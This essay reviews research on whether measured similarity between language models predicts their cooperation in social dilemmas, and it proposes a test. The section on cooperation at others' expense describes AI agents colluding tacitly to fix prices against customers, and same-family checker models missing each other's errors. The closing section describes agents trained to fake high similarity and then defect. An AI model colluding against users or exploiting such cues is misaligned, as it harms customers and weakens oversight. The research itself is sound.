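The same score can therefore justify cooperation for one pair but not for another. Kundu and colleagues tell the models how often two agents would agree if they answered at random, which is about 49% for the moral questions. This baseline doesn't correct for answers that nearly every model prefers. In one sample question, a lifeguard can either swim out to a struggling person or ignore them, and agreement on that is no evidence that two models would make the same choice in a dilemma.

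Even testing agents on the right game may not predict what they will do. Eight of the nine models defected essentially every time in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, so any two of the eight would have made the same choice in nearly every match. Once they learned that their partner was similar, six of the eight came to cooperate fully, but GPT 5.4 mini never did.

Copies of the same model can also choose differently. At a score of 50%, where the two actions have the same expected payoff, two runs of Kimi K2.6 both noticed the tie, but one cooperated and the other defected. If a model cooperates half the time at random, two copies with separate random numbers match only half the time, and neither copy's choice is evidence about the other's. Their choices may still correlate across many dilemmas, because both cooperate more in some than in others. But if an agent already knows which dilemma it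 faces and how often it cooperates there, its own choice gives it no further evidence about what its copy will do.

### Where the score comes from

Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models which test had supposedly produced the score. Seven of the ten tests were published benchmarks, on topics ranging from Newcomb-like decision problems to everyday interests, such as how much one would like to drive a bus. The eighth was the similarity experiment itself. The last two were controls, in which an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score was the share of matching results.

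The choice of benchmark made little difference, even though the prompt urged the models to think hard about how important the benchmark was. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the coin and dice scores as noise, but when those scores reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

The prompt may partly explain this result. After describing the coin tosses, it still described the other agent's decision-making as X% similar, and this figure as a measure of how alike the two reason about the same strategic problem. A model that accepted this description had a reason to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models don't challenge a false claim about a score. It provides less evidence about what they would do if they saw only the coin tosses and the number of matches.

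The researchers then computed real scores on four of the benchmarks, using 150 questions from each. One kind of score was usually the agreement rate. For the other kind, a model read another model's answers, its reasoning or both, and estimated how similar the two models were. The estimating model was not shown its own answers or told that anyone would use the estimate later.

Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level academic questions. The models' answers to these questions differed widely, but their estimates of similarity were still high. The estimates depended much more on which model was judging than on the benchmark or the model being judged. They fell when the judge saw only answers, so the written reasoning probably made other models seem more similar.

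Finally, the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. The table gives their mean payoffs, where 1 means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated.

| Source of the score | Agreement rate | Judged from answers and reasoning | Judged from answers | Judged from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
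| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

With these payoffs, the mean is always 1 plus the cooperation rate, so the models cooperated about 73% of the time when they saw scores from moral choices before choosing, and 2% of the time when they saw agreement rates from the exam. Most of the models cooperate when they see a high number, and a benchmark full of easy moral questions produces higher numbers than an exam with many possible wrong answers. The difference in cooperation therefore doesn't make moral questions a better measure of similarity.

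GPT 5.4 mini is the clearest case of similarity scores failing to predict a model's choice. On the personality, moral and Newcomb-like questions, it scored at least 62% similar to each of the other four models. Yet in the earlier experiments it had defected at every score, while Gemini and DeepSeek cooperated at high ones. A partner that cooperates because of such a score gets 0 whenever GPT 5.4 mini defects. If one of five models always defects, the mean payoff can be at most 1.8, which is also the highest mean payoff in the table.

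### How closely different models' choices match

The models' answers overlap a great deal. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. One group had only to give a valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching another player, and a third earned one for differing.

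| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For giving the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For giving different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Pairs of models that often agreed without a reward also tended to agree more often than other pairs when a reward was at stake, so an agreement rate measured in advance helps to rank pairs. But the rate changed with the incentives, and for pairs of models it fell from 36% to 8% when they were rewarded for differing. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma also has a reason to differ, because it does best when it defects and its partner cooperates. In this experiment, though, the players always had the same goal, and none gained by making another worse off.

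Models also share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models agreed on 48% to 63% of 46 hard science questions and shared some confident errors.

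Models look less similar when similarity is measured by correlation instead of by these raw rates. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether factual claims were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their written answers. When they instead used one kind of probe to read the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. If choices in a dilemma were correlated to the same degree, which nobody has shown, an evidential reasoner in the base game would have a very slight reason to cooperate with a model from its own family and no reason to cooperate with one from another family.

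Models may differ most in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models played coordination games similarly, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A similarity score based mostly on other kinds of games would not reflect these differences, and a score for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

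There is some evidence that similarity measured outside a game predicts how well a pair of models does in it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* measured how similarly two models represent the same texts internally, such as Wikipedia passages. Its regression linked a rise from no similarity to full similarity with about 35% more money per player in a public goods game. The link remained after the researchers accounted for differences in how much the two models contributed.

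That is encouraging, because the texts had nothing to do with cooperation. But the game lasted five rounds, and after each one the players received each other's choices and reasons. Similar models may have done better because they processed each other's explanations more accurately. They would not have this advantage in a one-shot dilemma, where there are no earlier explanations.

### Mechanisms that need no score

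Contracts and mediators can support cooperation without an estimate of how alike the agents are. Suppose the players in the base game agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A lone defector then keeps 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. A player facing a defector also does better by cooperating, which now yields 2 instead of 0. A mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Both arrangements need an outside party that the players trust to enforce the payment or act for them as agreed.

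*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these mechanisms with repeated play and with reputation, using six language models, four social dilemmas and more than 50,000 decisions. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 means mutual defection and 1 means full cooperation. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

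| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can each sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, so the large gaps come from how well the models use them. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier to understand, whereas an agent with a partner's record has to work out what the record predicts. An agent given a similarity score also has to work out what the score predicts.

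Kundu and colleagues place similarity scores from moral choices and personality questions second in this ranking, just above mediators. The comparison favours similarity scores because their result comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, where the models in *CoopEval* also did best, while the averages for the other mechanisms cover four games. Similarity scores worked much less well in the three-player public goods game. A contract also changes what a defector earns, whereas a similarity score does not, so GPT 5.4 mini can still take 3 from every partner that cooperates with it.

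### Cooperation at other people's expense

Some of the cooperation in these experiments would harm people outside the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which both studies used, two competing sellers each set a price between 2 and 5. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives the price down to 2. The benchmarks treat both sellers holding the price at 5 as full cooperation, but in a real market this would be price-fixing at the customers' expense. Gemini responded to similarity scores in this game much as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a high score led it to keep the price up.

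Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that evaluators should therefore ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears the harms. This is a particular problem for similarity scores because similar agents can collude without communicating. Two sellers that use the same model could keep prices high because each expects the other to reason as it does, without any agreement for a regulator to find.

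Similar agents can also harm people without colluding. Companies often use one model to check another's work, and the check fails when both make the same mistake. Using a checker from a different model family may not help much. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families.

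### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet shown that a similarity score computed on one set of tasks predicts matching choices in an unseen dilemma with real stakes. Za and colleagues come closest to predicting the choices themselves. Using five to ten calibration scenarios per model, they accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour in new scenarios, and up to 70% in the best case. But they predicted what each model would do, not whether two models would choose alike more often than their separate cooperation rates imply.

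To test this, researchers could score many pairs of models for similarity on ordinary tasks, then give each pair new dilemmas without revealing the score. The stakes could be real if the agents traded with their principals' money. The researchers would record both models' choices and calculate the correlation for each pair. If each model cooperates about half the time, a standard test needs about 240 dilemmas per pair to show that a true correlation of 0.5 is above the base game's threshold of 1/3. The researchers would also need to run each dilemma several times to distinguish a link between the agents from a shared reaction to its description.

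The experiment should show some pairs of agents their real similarity score before they choose, and show other pairs a random number presented as their score. If both groups cooperate equally often, the number works only as a cue, and anyone who can fake it can exploit the agents that respond to it. The experiment should also include agents whose principals have trained them to score as highly similar and then defect, because a score that works for ordinary models could still fail against these agents.
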